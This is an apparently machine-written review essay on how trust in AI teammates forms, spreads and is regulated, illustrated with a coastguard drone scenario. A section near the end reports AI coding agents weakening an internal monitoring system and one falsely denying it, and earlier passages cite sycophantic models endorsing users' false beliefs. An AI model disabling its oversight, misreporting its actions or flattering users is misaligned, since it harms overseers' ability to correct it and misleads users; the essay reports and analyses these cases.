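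*From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review, reports that people tend to see AI as a subordinate rather than a true teammate, and often find working with it less meaningful and motivating than working with another person.

Researchers also use "teammate" to mean different things. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment with 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, examined whether generative AI could provide the better performance, wider expertise and social engagement that people usually get from colleagues. An AI system could provide all of these without having to give up anything for a joint goal. A finding that AI is a good teammate in this sense would therefore have little bearing on the lending problem.

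### If the AI system is only a tool

The conflict over drones doesn't depend on the AI system being a teammate. If Shneiderman is right, the neighbour's drone system is a tool that another officer uses, and that officer can replace the system in the second table with no other changes. Each officer still does better for their own station by keeping its drones, but both stations end up worse off than if they had lent them. Neither officer can decide what to do just by knowing how accurate the software is.

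The officer now needs to trust the other officer and whoever decides how the software sets priorities. Strain tests are again tests of people. Negotiating with the AI system would be pointless if its user could change the setting.

The coastguard can also rewrite the software's objective, which it could not do with two human rivals. If the neighbour's system counted the results of both stations equally, its outcomes would be 6 when both lend, 4 when only one does and 2 when neither does. Lending would then be its better choice whatever the other station did, so its cooperation would not depend on trusting that station.

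That would solve only half of the problem. An officer who cared only about their own station could then keep every drone and still borrow the neighbour's. Their station would get 4 instead of 3, but the combined result would be 4 instead of 6. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, lists free-riding among the influences on people's commitment when they work with AI. To prevent it, the coastguard would need rules about lending, or would have to judge officers by how many people the two stations find in total.

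One organisation also cannot always rewrite the objective. The neighbouring drones might belong to a private harbour company that has promised its customers a certain level of cover. Li gives the example of connected self-driving cars, which could coordinate to keep traffic flowing while each passenger wants the fastest route. Such a car would serve a traffic system's goals as well as its passenger's, even if the passenger called it a tool. A passenger who knew how safely the car drives would still not know whether it was about to take a slower road to benefit others.

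Much of Chiou and Lee's case therefore holds even if AI systems are not teammates. Organisations still need to check whether people who share equipment get good results together, as well as whether each person relies on their own system appropriately. The claim that people need a two-way relationship of trust with an AI system is the part that depends most on the system having a role of its own. Such a relationship is unnecessary with software that applies a fixed rule, since the officer can learn the rule.

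The case for cooperation is more plausible when a system adjusts to the people who use it. Suppose the drone software learns that one officer usually refuses requests to lend drones, and starts offering spare drones to other stations first. No one at the coastguard may have chosen that policy. The officer's behaviour now affects what the system does, which in turn affects whether the officer lends. Whether the coastguard calls the system a teammate or a tool, the officer has to understand how it responds to a refusal in order to get drones when they are needed.

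## How trust in an AI teammate is built, lost and turned into suspicion

Drone software that learns to avoid asking an unhelpful officer has adapted to that officer without helping them. In their 2021 paper, Chiou and John Lee wanted designers to aim for a better kind of adaptation. They called it responsivity, meaning how well a system adapts to the person and situation it works with. An AI system that detects what an officer needs and acts on it gives the officer a reason to rely on it that accuracy figures don't provide.

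### Transparency, directability and responsivity

Suppose a drone turns for home halfway across the search area. The system is transparent if the screen shows the officer that the drone's battery is low, but the officer may be unable to change what the drone does. The system is also directable if the officer can order the drone to finish its current strip first.

The National Academies committee, following Johnson and Bradshaw, defines directability as being able to influence the other party and be influenced in return. For example, the system might prompt the officer to look again at one image before abandoning a sector.

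A responsive system would do more with the same information. It could send a replacement before the battery ran low and, if the officer was on the radio, wait until the call ended to mention it.

The committee thinks responsivity may be a more useful goal for teams than transparency, which is not always possible or necessary. People work well with animals, for example, even though animals cannot explain themselves. But the committee still wants people to be able to see what an AI system is doing. An officer who can't see where the drones are is unlikely to redirect them sensibly.

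Chiou and Jessica Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, add that more information can make matters worse. People who face too many options may tire of deciding, leave the work to the machine, and stop feeling responsible for it. Even a fast answer can do harm if it interrupts something important.

Directability also has drawbacks. In He and colleagues' study of language-model agents, people sometimes made the agent's plan worse by changing it.

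### Turning responsivity into a test

Responsivity is hard to study without first deciding what counts as evidence of it. Chiou and Jessica Lee knew of no instrument for measuring it and began to develop one with funding from the US Department of Defense. The project's own experts settled on a list of 15 problems that arise between people and machines and could affect trust, which they grouped under five working criteria.

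| Criterion | What the machine should do | Coastguard example |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Have the information, time and equipment the task needs, and promptly report any shortfall | Warns that spray has covered a camera lens |
| Human-centred | Anticipate the person's needs and notice what they miss | Repeats a flag that the officer scrolled past during a radio call |
| Collaboration | Make clear who does what, and take the initiative when appropriate | Proposes a search area but leaves launching the lifeboat to the officer |
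| Contextualization | Keep track of changes in the surroundings and in its own capabilities | Recognises that rising waves make its flags less reliable |
| Prioritization | Put shared goals ahead of one person's local goals | Sends a drone to the missing kayaker despite the officer's own search |

Prioritization means a responsive machine will sometimes refuse a request. It is also the criterion most likely to conflict with directability, since the officer may want to call the drone back. The criteria don't specify who decides the shared goal, although Chiou and Jessica Lee give a commander's goals as an example.

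To check the list of criteria, the researchers ran 16 database searches, which returned 2,981 articles, and selected 315 for full review. They reported substantial support for every criterion and no sign that any were missing. This is modest evidence, because they were looking for studies relevant to criteria they had already chosen, and the review was unfinished. Some criteria, such as the importance of feedback, were also much easier to support than others.

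By September 2025 the tool was called MATRIX and had six criteria. In *Validating a Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument for AI-Embedded Systems*, Lee, Chiou and colleagues (2025) made communication a separate criterion. For each item, a person rates how beneficial a behaviour would be and how often the machine does it, and the score depends on how well the two ratings match. In the paper's example, a machine that never detects what its user has missed still gets the top score if the user doesn't need it to, while one that rarely anticipates such misses scores low if doing so would be useful.

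In a survey, responsivity scores were significantly higher when a machine was doing a task that suited it. That is encouraging, but an ordinary questionnaire about usefulness might well have given the same result. The responsivity measure is worth having only if it predicts something that accuracy and usefulness do not.

An experiment designed for 110 people was meant to test whether a more responsive AI teammate leads to better-placed trust or better work. Participants search hundreds of news documents for a terrorist threat, with help from either a more or a less responsive language model. In pilot data, the more responsive version got higher responsivity scores, so people could apparently tell the two apart. The researchers had not yet reported the effects on trust or work.

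### Trust from one night to the next

An officer who works with the same system for months will revise their trust many times. McGrath and colleagues propose CHAI-T, a framework for studying this that borrows its structure from research on human teams. It divides a team's work into episodes, such as one night's search. Each episode begins with inputs, including the officer's experience, the system's abilities and the setting. Trust and team processes, such as coordinating and watching for each other's errors, turn these inputs into results. The results and the trust that remains become inputs to the next episode.

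In the framework, the same feature can have different effects at different times. Explanations might matter a lot in an officer's first weeks with a system and much less after a year. Initial levels of trust can differ too. McGrath and colleagues cite a review which found that trust in robots tends to start low and rise, while trust in AI without a body tends to start high and fall. Jones and colleagues' experiments with chatbots fit the second pattern.

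The 2024 paper that proposes CHAI-T does not test it. Because the literature lists more than 470 influences on trust, McGrath and colleagues recommend building a separate model for each kind of team. That is sensible, but it means the framework makes few testable predictions until someone fills in the details. McGrath and colleagues also warn that processes from human teams may not carry over to teams with AI.

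The committee wanted mathematical models of how trust changes, and pointed to research that used differential equations to predict how marriages turn out from the way partners communicate. Such a model for the coastguard could start from a finding the committee reports, that a system's failures affect trust more than its successes. Let T be the officer's trust, from 0 to 1:

after a success, T becomes T + a(1 − T)

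after a failure, T becomes T − bT

Here a is the share of the remaining distance to 1 that trust moves when it rises, and b is the share of the remaining distance to 0 that it moves when it falls. The table shows the trust of an officer who starts at 80% and sees two successes, one failure and then nine more successes. The rates are invented for illustration.

| Point in the sequence | a = 0.1, b = 0.3 | a = 0.1, b = 0.1 |
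|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 80% |
| After two successes | 84% | 84% |
| After one failure | 59% | 75% |
| After four more successes | 73% | 84% |
| After nine more successes | 84% | 90% |

The officer needs nine successes to recover from one failure if the rates are unequal, and four if they are equal. Even with equal rates, the failure changes trust much more than any single success does, because the officer expected a success. So an experimental finding that failures have more effect does not show that people treat the machine unfairly.

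The two officers differ more in the long run. If the system is right with probability p, average trust settles where gains and losses balance:

T = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

With equal rates, trust settles at p, so an officer using a system that is right 90% of the time ends up with 90% trust. With the unequal rates, trust settles at 75%, so the officer continues to undertrust the system.

Giving failures extra weight can still be reasonable if a failure might mean the system has broken. Say there is a 90% chance that the system is working normally and is 95% accurate, and a 10% chance that a fault has cut its accuracy to 50%. The officer should expect it to be right about 91% of the time. One correct answer should, by Bayes's theorem, raise that figure to 93%, and one wrong answer should lower it to 71%.

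### Repairing trust

de Visser, Momen and colleagues (2023), in *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams*, distinguish repair, which raises trust that has fallen too low, from dampening, which lowers trust that is too high. A system might repair trust by explaining an error, or dampen it by showing examples of its past failures.

In the model above, an explanation that immediately restored half of the lost trust would cut the recovery from nine successes to six. Whether this faster recovery is justified depends on what caused the failure and whether it has been fixed. The officer should trust the system roughly as much as before if a technician has cleaned the lens that caused the error, but an apology alone gives the officer no reason to think another error is less likely.

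One faulty system can also reduce people's trust in reliable ones. de Visser and colleagues describe an experiment in which about 160 people supervised four drones that identified targets automatically. For some people all four drones were perfectly accurate, and for others one was right only 70% of the time. Participants who received information about performance rightly trusted the faulty drone much less. But they also trusted the three perfect drones less, and checked their work more often, than people whose four drones were all perfect. In Lee and Moray's earlier experiments, distrust of a faulty controller did not spread to controllers that worked independently of it, so the effect probably depends on how separate the machines seem.

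The kind of failure also affects trust, as the selfish agent in Li's Mars game showed. Research by the Gaming Research Integration for Learning Lab suggests that repairing trust is more complicated than raising it in one step. Changes in people's emotions and behaviour affected trust differently depending on how the agent tried to repair it.

de Visser and colleagues think that teammates build up "relationship equity", a running balance of helpful and costly acts, including social and emotional ones. An officer with a good history with the drones might forgive an error that would put a newcomer off. That is useful if the history consists of boats found. It is more worrying if the history consists of pleasant conversations.

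### Trust that a system has not earned

A system can seem attentive and considerate without being right. If responsivity raises trust regardless of the system's reliability, designing for it will produce overtrust. This is the main objection to making relationships a goal.

Research on language models gives the objection a good deal of support. In 2025, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues at the University of Oxford trained five models to give warmer, more empathetic answers. The warmer versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals on tasks such as giving medical advice. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad.

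Myra Cheng and colleagues found in 2025 that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. In experiments with 1,604 participants in total, a sycophantic model, one that flatters or agrees too readily, left people more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. Participants still trusted that model more than a less agreeable one and were more willing to use it again.

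Neither study shows both that warmth leads a model to make errors and that users then trust it when they shouldn't. Ibrahim's team measured the models' errors, and Cheng's team measured users' trust, mostly on questions without a checkable answer. Both used models that are now old, and developers can train against sycophancy. But together, the results describe a system that becomes less reliable and more trusted at the same time.

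The coastguard could run into the same problem. Suppose an officer classifies 80% of images correctly and an independent system classifies 90% correctly. They will agree on 74% of images (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). A second system repeats the officer's answers, so it always agrees and is right 80% of the time. An officer who never learns the true answers, and judges each system by how often its answers seem sensible, will prefer the second system. Yet when the independent system disagrees with the officer, it is right 69% of the time (18 of every 26 disagreements).

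The second system would not count as responsive under Chiou and Jessica Lee's definition, because it never detects what the officer has missed and it puts the officer's opinion ahead of the shared goal of finding boats. The objection is therefore weaker against the definition than against attempts to measure responsivity through users' impressions, because an officer who hasn't realised that they missed a boat can't mark the system down for failing to mention it.

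The people who fund such research may also want something other than well-placed trust. ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory, funds the study meant to validate the responsivity tool. Its page on the study, *Advancing Trust in Human-Machine Systems*, mentions appropriate trust but also presents the project as a search for what makes people adopt AI. One ARLIS director welcomes concepts that "increase people's willingness to rely on AI". The researchers hypothesize that more responsive systems will increase trust and, through it, improve performance.

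To test whether the extra trust in a more responsive system is deserved, researchers would have to vary the system's accuracy as well as its responsivity. If responsivity raised trust in an inaccurate system as much as in an accurate one, it would be making calibration worse. A coastguard could run a simpler check by giving the system cases where an officer is confident but wrong and seeing whether it flags the error.

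People do not always rely on an AI they rate as trustworthy, which limits the danger somewhat. In another study that de Visser and colleagues describe, people questioned an AI agent about moral problems through either a humanlike robot or a website. They rated the agent as highly trustworthy but had little intention of relying on it, and found it lacking because it could not justify its judgements.

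Even so, calibration seems to be a necessary limit on relational goals. A coastguard can reasonably want a system that is easy to work with, as long as the officers who like it best are no worse than the others at noticing when it is wrong. McGrath and colleagues accept this limit, since they define the best level of trust as the one that matches the system's capabilities.

### Distrust as something other than low trust

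Lowering an officer's trust can prevent overtrust, but it also makes the officer use good advice less. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, instead propose encouraging a "healthy" distrust alongside trust. They follow a 1998 argument by Lewicki, McAllister and Bies about people in organisations. On this view, a person with low trust merely lacks hope that another party will help, while a person with high distrust expects harm and stays on guard.

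Someone can have high trust and high distrust at once, pursuing the benefits of a relationship while watching for its dangers. For example, an officer may expect the drone software to work well on 99 nights out of 100 and still check every night that its alarms are on. If an unnoticed dead alarm would be 10,000 times as bad as the inconvenience of a check, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of finding a dead alarm exceeds 1 in 10,000.

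Common questionnaires cannot show this combination. The most frequently used one, the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation, has 12 items, of which five measure distrust. Researchers often reverse the scores on those five and add everything together. On a scale from 1 to 7, a reversed score is 8 minus the original. Three officers with very different attitudes can then get the same result:

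| Officer | Average on 7 trust items | Average on 5 distrust items | Combined average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no strong feelings | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Hopeful and watchful | 6 | 6.8 | 4 |
| Expects neither help nor harm | 2 | 1.2 | 4 |

A coastguard that saw only the last column would give all three officers the same training, even though the second may already be using the system well and the third may be ignoring it.

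Several findings suggest that trust and distrust are distinct. When Spain and colleagues analysed answers to the checklist, they found two related factors instead of opposite ends of one scale. Studies of online banking, shopping and workplace software also found the two distinct. In research on websites offering expert advice, a general disposition to distrust was a better predictor of whether people saw high risks than a disposition to trust. The committee adds that when highly reliable automation fails, people's trust can split into two clusters, and personality differences do not explain the split well. It suggests that people may switch between looking for reasons to trust a teammate and actively suspecting it, for example of having been hacked.

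The evidence is weaker than this list makes it look. People often answer negatively worded questions differently from positive ones, so a questionnaire can produce a second factor even when the answers reflect only one attitude. Peters and Visser admit that there have been few direct tests, and that some of the studies that favour separating trust from distrust tied both to the same causes, and in one case to the same effects. This makes it hard to say what the second concept adds. A better test would be whether distrust predicts something that low trust does not. One research team has suggested measuring how closely people monitor a system.

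Peters and Visser want distrust to lead people to refuse an AI system's advice when it is wrong and only then, but much of this is possible without distrust. Lee and See would call it high resolution, and an officer can achieve it by learning that the system performs poorly in breaking waves. The officer doesn't need to be suspicious, because nobody is trying to deceive them when the system mistakes a wave for a boat. Distrust is useful when the system itself might mislead the officer or interfere with the means of checking it.

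### Capable agents that weakened their own monitoring

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two incidents of this kind. While doing coding work for the company, two of its AI agents had weakened parts of an internal system for detecting misbehaviour. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, OpenAI said both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards but interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One agent then falsely told its user that it had not weakened them.

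Neither agent failed because the coding was too hard. A person who knew exactly how often these agents wrote correct code would still have known little about whether they would leave the monitoring alone or give an honest account afterwards.

Lee and See's three grounds for trust also fit this case imperfectly, because Lee and See define a system's purpose as what its designers intended. OpenAI's designers did not intend the agents to weaken the monitoring. An officer who uses a highly capable agent may therefore need to judge the agent's conduct separately from its maker's good faith.

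How suspicious to be depends on why the agents disabled their monitoring, which OpenAI could not satisfactorily explain. They may have misread their instructions, in which case clearer instructions would help. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports OpenAI's suggestion that the cause could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents pursued their task too stubbornly. The company was also testing whether its models tend to avoid being monitored and look for reasons to justify it. Only the last explanation would call for distrust in the full sense, but an officer whose alarm was off would be in the same danger under all three.

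The incidents do not show how common such behaviour is. OpenAI had begun regular reports on unexpected behaviour the month before, including cases of models concealing mistakes. It cautioned that these were individual instances, not evidence of frequency (The Korea Times, *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, 2026). Treating every agent as an adversary because of two cases would be a mistake, and could lead to a great deal of disuse.

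The incidents undermine the assumption that people will see a system's failures and adjust. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time but hides half of its errors, so the officer sees an apparent success rate of 95%. In the updating model with equal rates, the officer's trust settles at 95%, above the 90% that an honest system of the same quality would get. With the unequal rates, trust settles at 86% for the dishonest system and 75% for the honest one. The officer has learned correctly from everything they saw, but trusts the dishonest system more because it hid half of its errors.

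More feedback from the same source will not correct this. The coastguard would need a record that the drone software cannot change, such as the lifeboat crews' reports of what they found. It would also need a way to check that its alarms are working without relying on the software. OpenAI drew a similar conclusion and said it was making its monitoring harder for models to disable.

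## How trust spreads through teams and organisations

Reports from the lifeboat crews would give the officer evidence that the drone software can't alter, but they would also expose the officer to other people's opinions of it. The crews have views of the software, and so do the officers at the next station and the managers who bought it. Most of the experiments described so far paired one person with one system, and Chiou and Lee's model of trust also covers only two parties. The National Academies committee, which reproduces the model, notes that it does not cover groups of three or more, or how distrust might spread through a network by reputation.

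### How one person's trust reaches another

An officer can form a view of the drone software before using it. The software may have a good reputation along the coast, or a colleague may complain about it. The officer may watch someone experienced act on its flags without checking them. The coastguard may have certified it, so the officer knows that somebody tested it, though perhaps only in calm water. The committee expects reputation and gossip to matter more as AI systems take on more independent roles.

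A colleague's behaviour seems to affect how much a person trusts an AI. *You, Me, and the AI* (2025) describes an online experiment with people who had work experience, and an observational study in which people had money at stake and worked with an AI with a physical body. In both, a person's trust in the AI closely followed their human teammate's. The link vanished when the person thought the teammate was not very trustworthy. The observational study is weaker evidence of influence, because two people who watch the same machine may reach the same opinion independently.

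Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, interviewed 36 people who had each worked in a three-member team with AI. They also found that opinions of an AI teammate spread more readily when the listener trusted the source. That source could be another AI, so one system can apparently damage or improve another's reputation.

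It is often sensible to listen to colleagues, who may have seen failures the officer has not. But gossip makes it easy to count the same failure several times. In the earlier example of a system that might have developed a fault, one wrong answer lowered the accuracy an officer should expect from 91% to 71%. If three colleagues each mention that error, an officer who mistakes their reports for three separate errors, but otherwise reasons correctly, will expect an accuracy of only 50%.

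### People who do not operate the system

The coxswain doesn't operate the drone software but steers the lifeboat to the places it flags. Researchers call such people passive users, as opposed to active users like the officer. The committee cites work by Montague, Xu and Chiou on how trust in a technology affects both groups. It also mentions incidental users, who are neither a system's customers nor its intended beneficiaries, such as a sailor who shares the bay with low-flying drones.

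Passive users often have worse evidence than active users. The coxswain remembers every needless launch, but never hears about the flags the officer rightly rejected or the hours of empty sea the system rightly left unflagged. The coxswain also can't switch the system off or look at its confidence scores, so their distrust can show only in how they treat the people who use it.

In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) tested how people in this position judge a human expert and the AI system supporting that expert. In their experiment, 157 participants played students planning their courses with a human adviser. For some participants, the adviser failed to notice that a course choice was invalid. Depending on the condition, the adviser worked alone, asked an AI assistant to verify the plan, or had an assistant that monitored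 the conversation and stepped in automatically. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

Participants trusted the adviser less after a mistake and were less willing to use it again, even though someone had corrected the mistake. They did not trust the AI assistant more for catching it. Having an assistant made no significant difference, and neither did having it step in automatically. The drop in trust was smallest with automatic monitoring and largest when the adviser worked alone, but the study, with six groups of about 26 people, was too small to detect a modest effect. Participants also had only one short exchange with the adviser, and little depended on it.

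If the same pattern holds at sea, an AI system that visibly corrects the officer will improve the search but lower the coxswain's opinion of the officer. An officer who expects this has a reason to prefer a system that corrects them privately, or to avoid any system that corrects them. Neither preference depends on how accurate the officer thinks the system is.

### One doubtful member in a team of three

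*Distributed dynamic team trust in human, artificial intelligence, and robot teaming* (2020), a chapter that the committee credits to Huang and colleagues, proposes a framework that treats trust as spread across a team and changing over time. In a team with an AI agent, each person's trust in the agent affects how they work, how far they trust the other people, and how far those people trust the agent. By contrast, most existing measures record only one user's trust in one machine on one occasion.

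Suppose the officer works in a team with a drone pilot and the coxswain. In calm water, 90% of the system's flags are real boats. The officer and the pilot know this and would send the lifeboat to every flag immediately. The coxswain, who had two wasted trips last winter, thinks the figure is about 40% and won't launch until a drone has gone back for a closer look, which takes 15 minutes.

Over a season with 30 calm-water flags, 27 of them real boats, the closer looks prevent three needless launches, but they use seven and a half hours of drone time and delay help to each of the 27 boats by 15 minutes. The officer and the pilot still trust the system as much as it deserves, but they now check every flag because the lifeboat won't be sent out otherwise. A researcher who watched them work would conclude that they undertrust the system.

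Averaging the team's answers to a questionnaire would not help much. Ratings of 90%, 90% and 40% average 73%, which matches no member's rating. Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues (2023), in *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, point out that researchers use "team trust" to mean either a person's trust in the team as a whole or the pattern of trust among its members. They consider averages a possible way to combine the two but advise caution in choosing a method. The coastguard team's behaviour depends on who can block a launch. The team behaves like its least trusting member if everyone has to agree, and like its most trusting member if any one of them can order a launch.

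The coxswain may also change the others' minds. Suppose the officer and the coxswain talk after each shift, and each moves a fifth of the way towards the other's opinion. If we ignore anything they learn from the system itself, the officer goes from 90% to 80% on the first night and the coxswain from 40% to 50%. After five nights they nearly agree, at about 67% and 63%, but both figures are far too low.

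Members of real teams may not come to agree on how much to trust automation. In *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, Renata and Lee simulated people who talked to each other, took turns and had their own experiences with automation. Trust within the simulated teams did not settle at similar levels, which matched data from human participants. Small early differences could lead to very different endpoints. Renata and Lee argue that earlier studies may have made trust appear to converge because they usually lasted only hours or days. Their concern was long missions such as deep space travel, but a lifeboat station also keeps the same people together for years. They suggest structured debriefs or a shared display of how the automation has performed, either of which would give the coxswain the same evidence as the officer.

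### Experiments with mixed teams

In a 2026 experiment by Duan et al., 40 people flew simulated reconnaissance missions in pairs of linked teams. Each team had two people and an AI. Distrust of the AI spread more easily than trust, both within and between teams. Within a team, people formed their opinions by working with the AI directly, but word of mouth had more influence between teams, and it mostly spread distrust. People also favoured their own team when deciding whom to believe. For the coastguard, this suggests that complaints from the next station could do lasting damage to trust, because officers who haven't used that station's system can't easily check them.

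Forty people is a small sample, and members of the same team influenced each other, so it provides less independent evidence than forty unconnected people would. It is also unclear how much the spread of distrust affects teams' results. *Wen Duan CV* lists another paper, still under review, whose title describes contagion of trust and distrust without contagion of performance.

Other experiments have looked at whether trust in an AI teammate is correlated with trust between the people on the team. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming*, had a person secretly play an autonomous agent in a drone-flying team. Low-performing teams trusted the agent less than other teams did, and trust in it fell over time. According to a presentation to the National Academies, lower trust in the AI was also correlated with lower trust in human teammates.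 These correlations don't show that distrust caused the poor performance, because a team that keeps missing its targets may lose faith in all its members, human or not.

The kind of failure may matter too. In *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance*, an AI in a three-member team behaved unethically. Trust in the AI fell but returned to its original level by the third mission, while trust in the human teammate was mostly unaffected. People's trust in either teammate was not significantly related to their own performance. The paper contrasts this with earlier research on AI teammates that failed through incompetence.

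The number of people in a team might also affect trust. Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *Would you trust an AI team member?*, found lower trust in two-member teams when the other member was an AI rather than a person. There was no such difference in three-member teams, which were studied with 318 participants. The presentation to the National Academies also reports that people who became the only human in a team trusted their AI teammate less. Having another person in the team may make it easier to accept an AI, although the participants had only brief and very restricted contact, according to PsyPost's *Trust in human vs AI teammates depends on team size, study finds*.

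An AI system can change how people talk to each other even if they don't trust it. In an experiment in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024), teams worked with either a helpful or an unhelpful AI assistant. They trusted the unhelpful one significantly less, but it still drew their attention to the parts of the task it mentioned and influenced the words they used. Participants generally saw the assistant as an outsider, which the paper suggests could strengthen their bond with each other. *Less Trust, More Mirroring Words* (2025) examined a similar effect with 42 people in a resource game. A teammate working for the researchers expressed high, neutral or low trust in the AI, and the paper links lower trust to more copying of words, as a response to uncertainty.

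A coastguard could not stop a bad system from influencing a search just by making its officers sceptical. If the northern sector keeps appearing in the system's output, even sceptical officers may spend the shift discussing that sector.

Researchers have studied the AI's own features much more than the people around it. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* describes a 2025 literature review by Duan and others as concentrating on features of the agent, such as its transparency and reliability. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* itself covers 104 studies published since 2015, many of them in games, aviation and military settings. Performance was the most common subject, followed by trust. The paper calls for studies that follow teams over time in their real workplaces.

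### What organisations reward and punish

People sometimes have to follow a system whatever they think of it, most clearly in workplaces where managers set a target for agreeing with it. In 2023, the STAT reporters Casey Ross and Bob Herman described such a target at NaviHealth, a company owned by the US insurer UnitedHealth Group. According to internal documents and former employees, managers wanted the length of patients' rehabilitation stays to be within 1% of what an algorithm predicted, and employees who missed the target risked losing their jobs. The company said the tool was a guide and did not decide what the insurer covered. Even with calibrated trust in the algorithm, an employee who thought a prediction was wrong would have had a strong reason to follow it.

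Lack of time and fear of blame can have the same effect without an explicit target. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the category but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Researchers attributed this to a lack of time, fear of repercussions from superiors, and a belief that the software was objective. Only the last reason concerns trust, so training clerks to be more sceptical would not have addressed the other two.

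Anna Kawakami and colleagues found a similar mixture in 2022, when they interviewed and observed workers at a US child welfare agency who used an algorithm's risk score to help decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. The workers' use of the score depended partly on how they thought the algorithm's abilities compared with their own, as Lee and See would expect. It also depended on what they knew about a family that the algorithm did not take into account, on whether the score measured what they were trying to decide, and on pressure from the organisation, including a sense that they should not disagree with the score too often.

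It also matters who can see a system's errors. The UK Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches after its Horizon accounting software showed money missing. The software had faults that could create false shortfalls. Many of the accused suspected this, but helpline staff told them that nobody else was having the problem. Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, kept a log of known errors that the branches couldn't see. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. Horizon wasn't AI, but the case shows that an operator's well-founded distrust can achieve little when the institutions around them trust the system and hold the evidence.

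Even honest organisations can hide errors by recording them separately. If a fault makes the coastguard's system miss one boat a year at each of 20 stations, staff at each station see only one miss, which looks like bad luck. Someone who saw all 20 cases together would probably look for a common cause.

Doubt can also get lost as information moves up an organisation. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, calls this "qualification attrition". Suppose the system gives a shape in the water a 70% chance of being the missing boat. The officer reports a probable sighting in poor visibility, an AI tool shortens this to "probable sighting", and a manager writes in a briefing that the drones have located the boat. The regional commander then calls off the search everywhere else. Everyone may have relied reasonably on the system or on each other, but the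 commander never learned about the 30% chance that the boat was somewhere else.

Hill presents this as a theory and has not tested it. If it is right, calibrating each person's trust is not enough, because the commander lacks the facts on which to base that trust. The coastguard would need to pass the original 70% and the note about visibility to whoever makes the final decision.

### Field experiments and the problem of attribution

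Large field experiments with AI in workplace teams have mostly measured things other than how trust spreads. In the Procter & Gamble experiment mentioned earlier, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues had employees develop product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without generative AI. Compared with ideas from individuals without AI, ideas from pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, and ideas from individuals with AI scored 0.37 higher. The researchers also measured time spent, the range of expertise in the ideas, and how people felt about the work.

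Also in 2025, Harang Ju and Sinan Aral assigned more than 2,000 people to create advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. In the version of the results published that March, people working with AI sent 23% fewer social messages and produced 60% more per worker. Pairs with AI wrote better text but made worse images than human pairs.

Both experiments mainly measured output, quality, communication and emotion, not trust. An employee might have used the AI because they trusted it, because it saved effort, or because the experiment provided it. Ju and Aral's design also couldn't show trust passing between colleagues, since a person paired with an AI had no human partner. The Procter & Gamble design was suited to that question because some participants had both a human partner and AI.

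In *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, Brewer, Baker and colleagues measured team trust in the field, among army crews during live-fire exercises in Colorado in 2020. Such measurements are harder to interpret than to collect. Cohen and colleagues observe that a person may carry out a team's decision for many social reasons besides trust in the team. Asking people directly about their trust is also difficult, because some will not count the AI as part of "the team", and telling them to do so may change how they see the AI.

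A serious objection to the broader research programme that Chiou, Lee and the committee propose is that it is hard to tell whether trust caused an improvement. If a coastguard introduces drone software and finds more boats, the cause could be trust between the stations, but it could also be the accuracy of the software, extra training or a mild winter.

An experiment could separate some of these. It could involve 40 stations that all use the same software. At half of them, chosen at random, a respected coxswain presents the software's true record. Independently, half of the stations adopt a rule that nobody has to justify rejecting a flag. Researchers confidentially ask the officers about trust before their shifts, then record which flags the officers follow, how the lifeboat crews respond and how many people the crews rescue. Each officer also judges a set of test images alone, with answers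 that no colleague will see.

If the presentation changes both the officers' private answers and their behaviour on shift, it has probably changed what they believe about the software. If it changes only their behaviour in front of colleagues, social pressure is the more likely explanation. If the new rule changes how they use the flags but not their trust, blame was the obstacle.

The researchers would have to assign whole stations, because officers at the same station talk to each other. This makes the experiment expensive. The number of officers it is effectively worth is

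effective number = total number / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where m is the number of officers per station and r is the correlation between the answers of officers at the same station. With 400 officers, ten per station and a correlation of 0.2, the experiment has the statistical power of one with about 143 independent officers. The more readily trust spreads, the higher the correlation becomes and the more stations the researchers need.

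Even this design would not prove that the presentation affected rescues by changing trust. The presentation might also teach officers something useful about breaking waves, or make the lifeboat crews more willing to launch. Another group of stations could get the same facts in a written notice instead of from the coxswain. Any difference between the two groups would then come from who delivered the message.

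## What rules on human oversight ask for

Regulators and armed forces have to decide what to require before anyone has run an experiment on that scale. Their current rules draw on both goals. They require operators to understand a system's limits, and organisations to train those operators and give them the power to act. The rules require very little evidence that either measure has worked.

### The EU AI Act

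The AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI. Its oversight duties cover "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Suppose the coastguard's boat detector counts as high-risk. The company that built it is the provider, and the coastguard is the deployer.

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes amendments up to July 2026, the provider has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

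- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on output automatically or too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override what it produces
- stop it safely.

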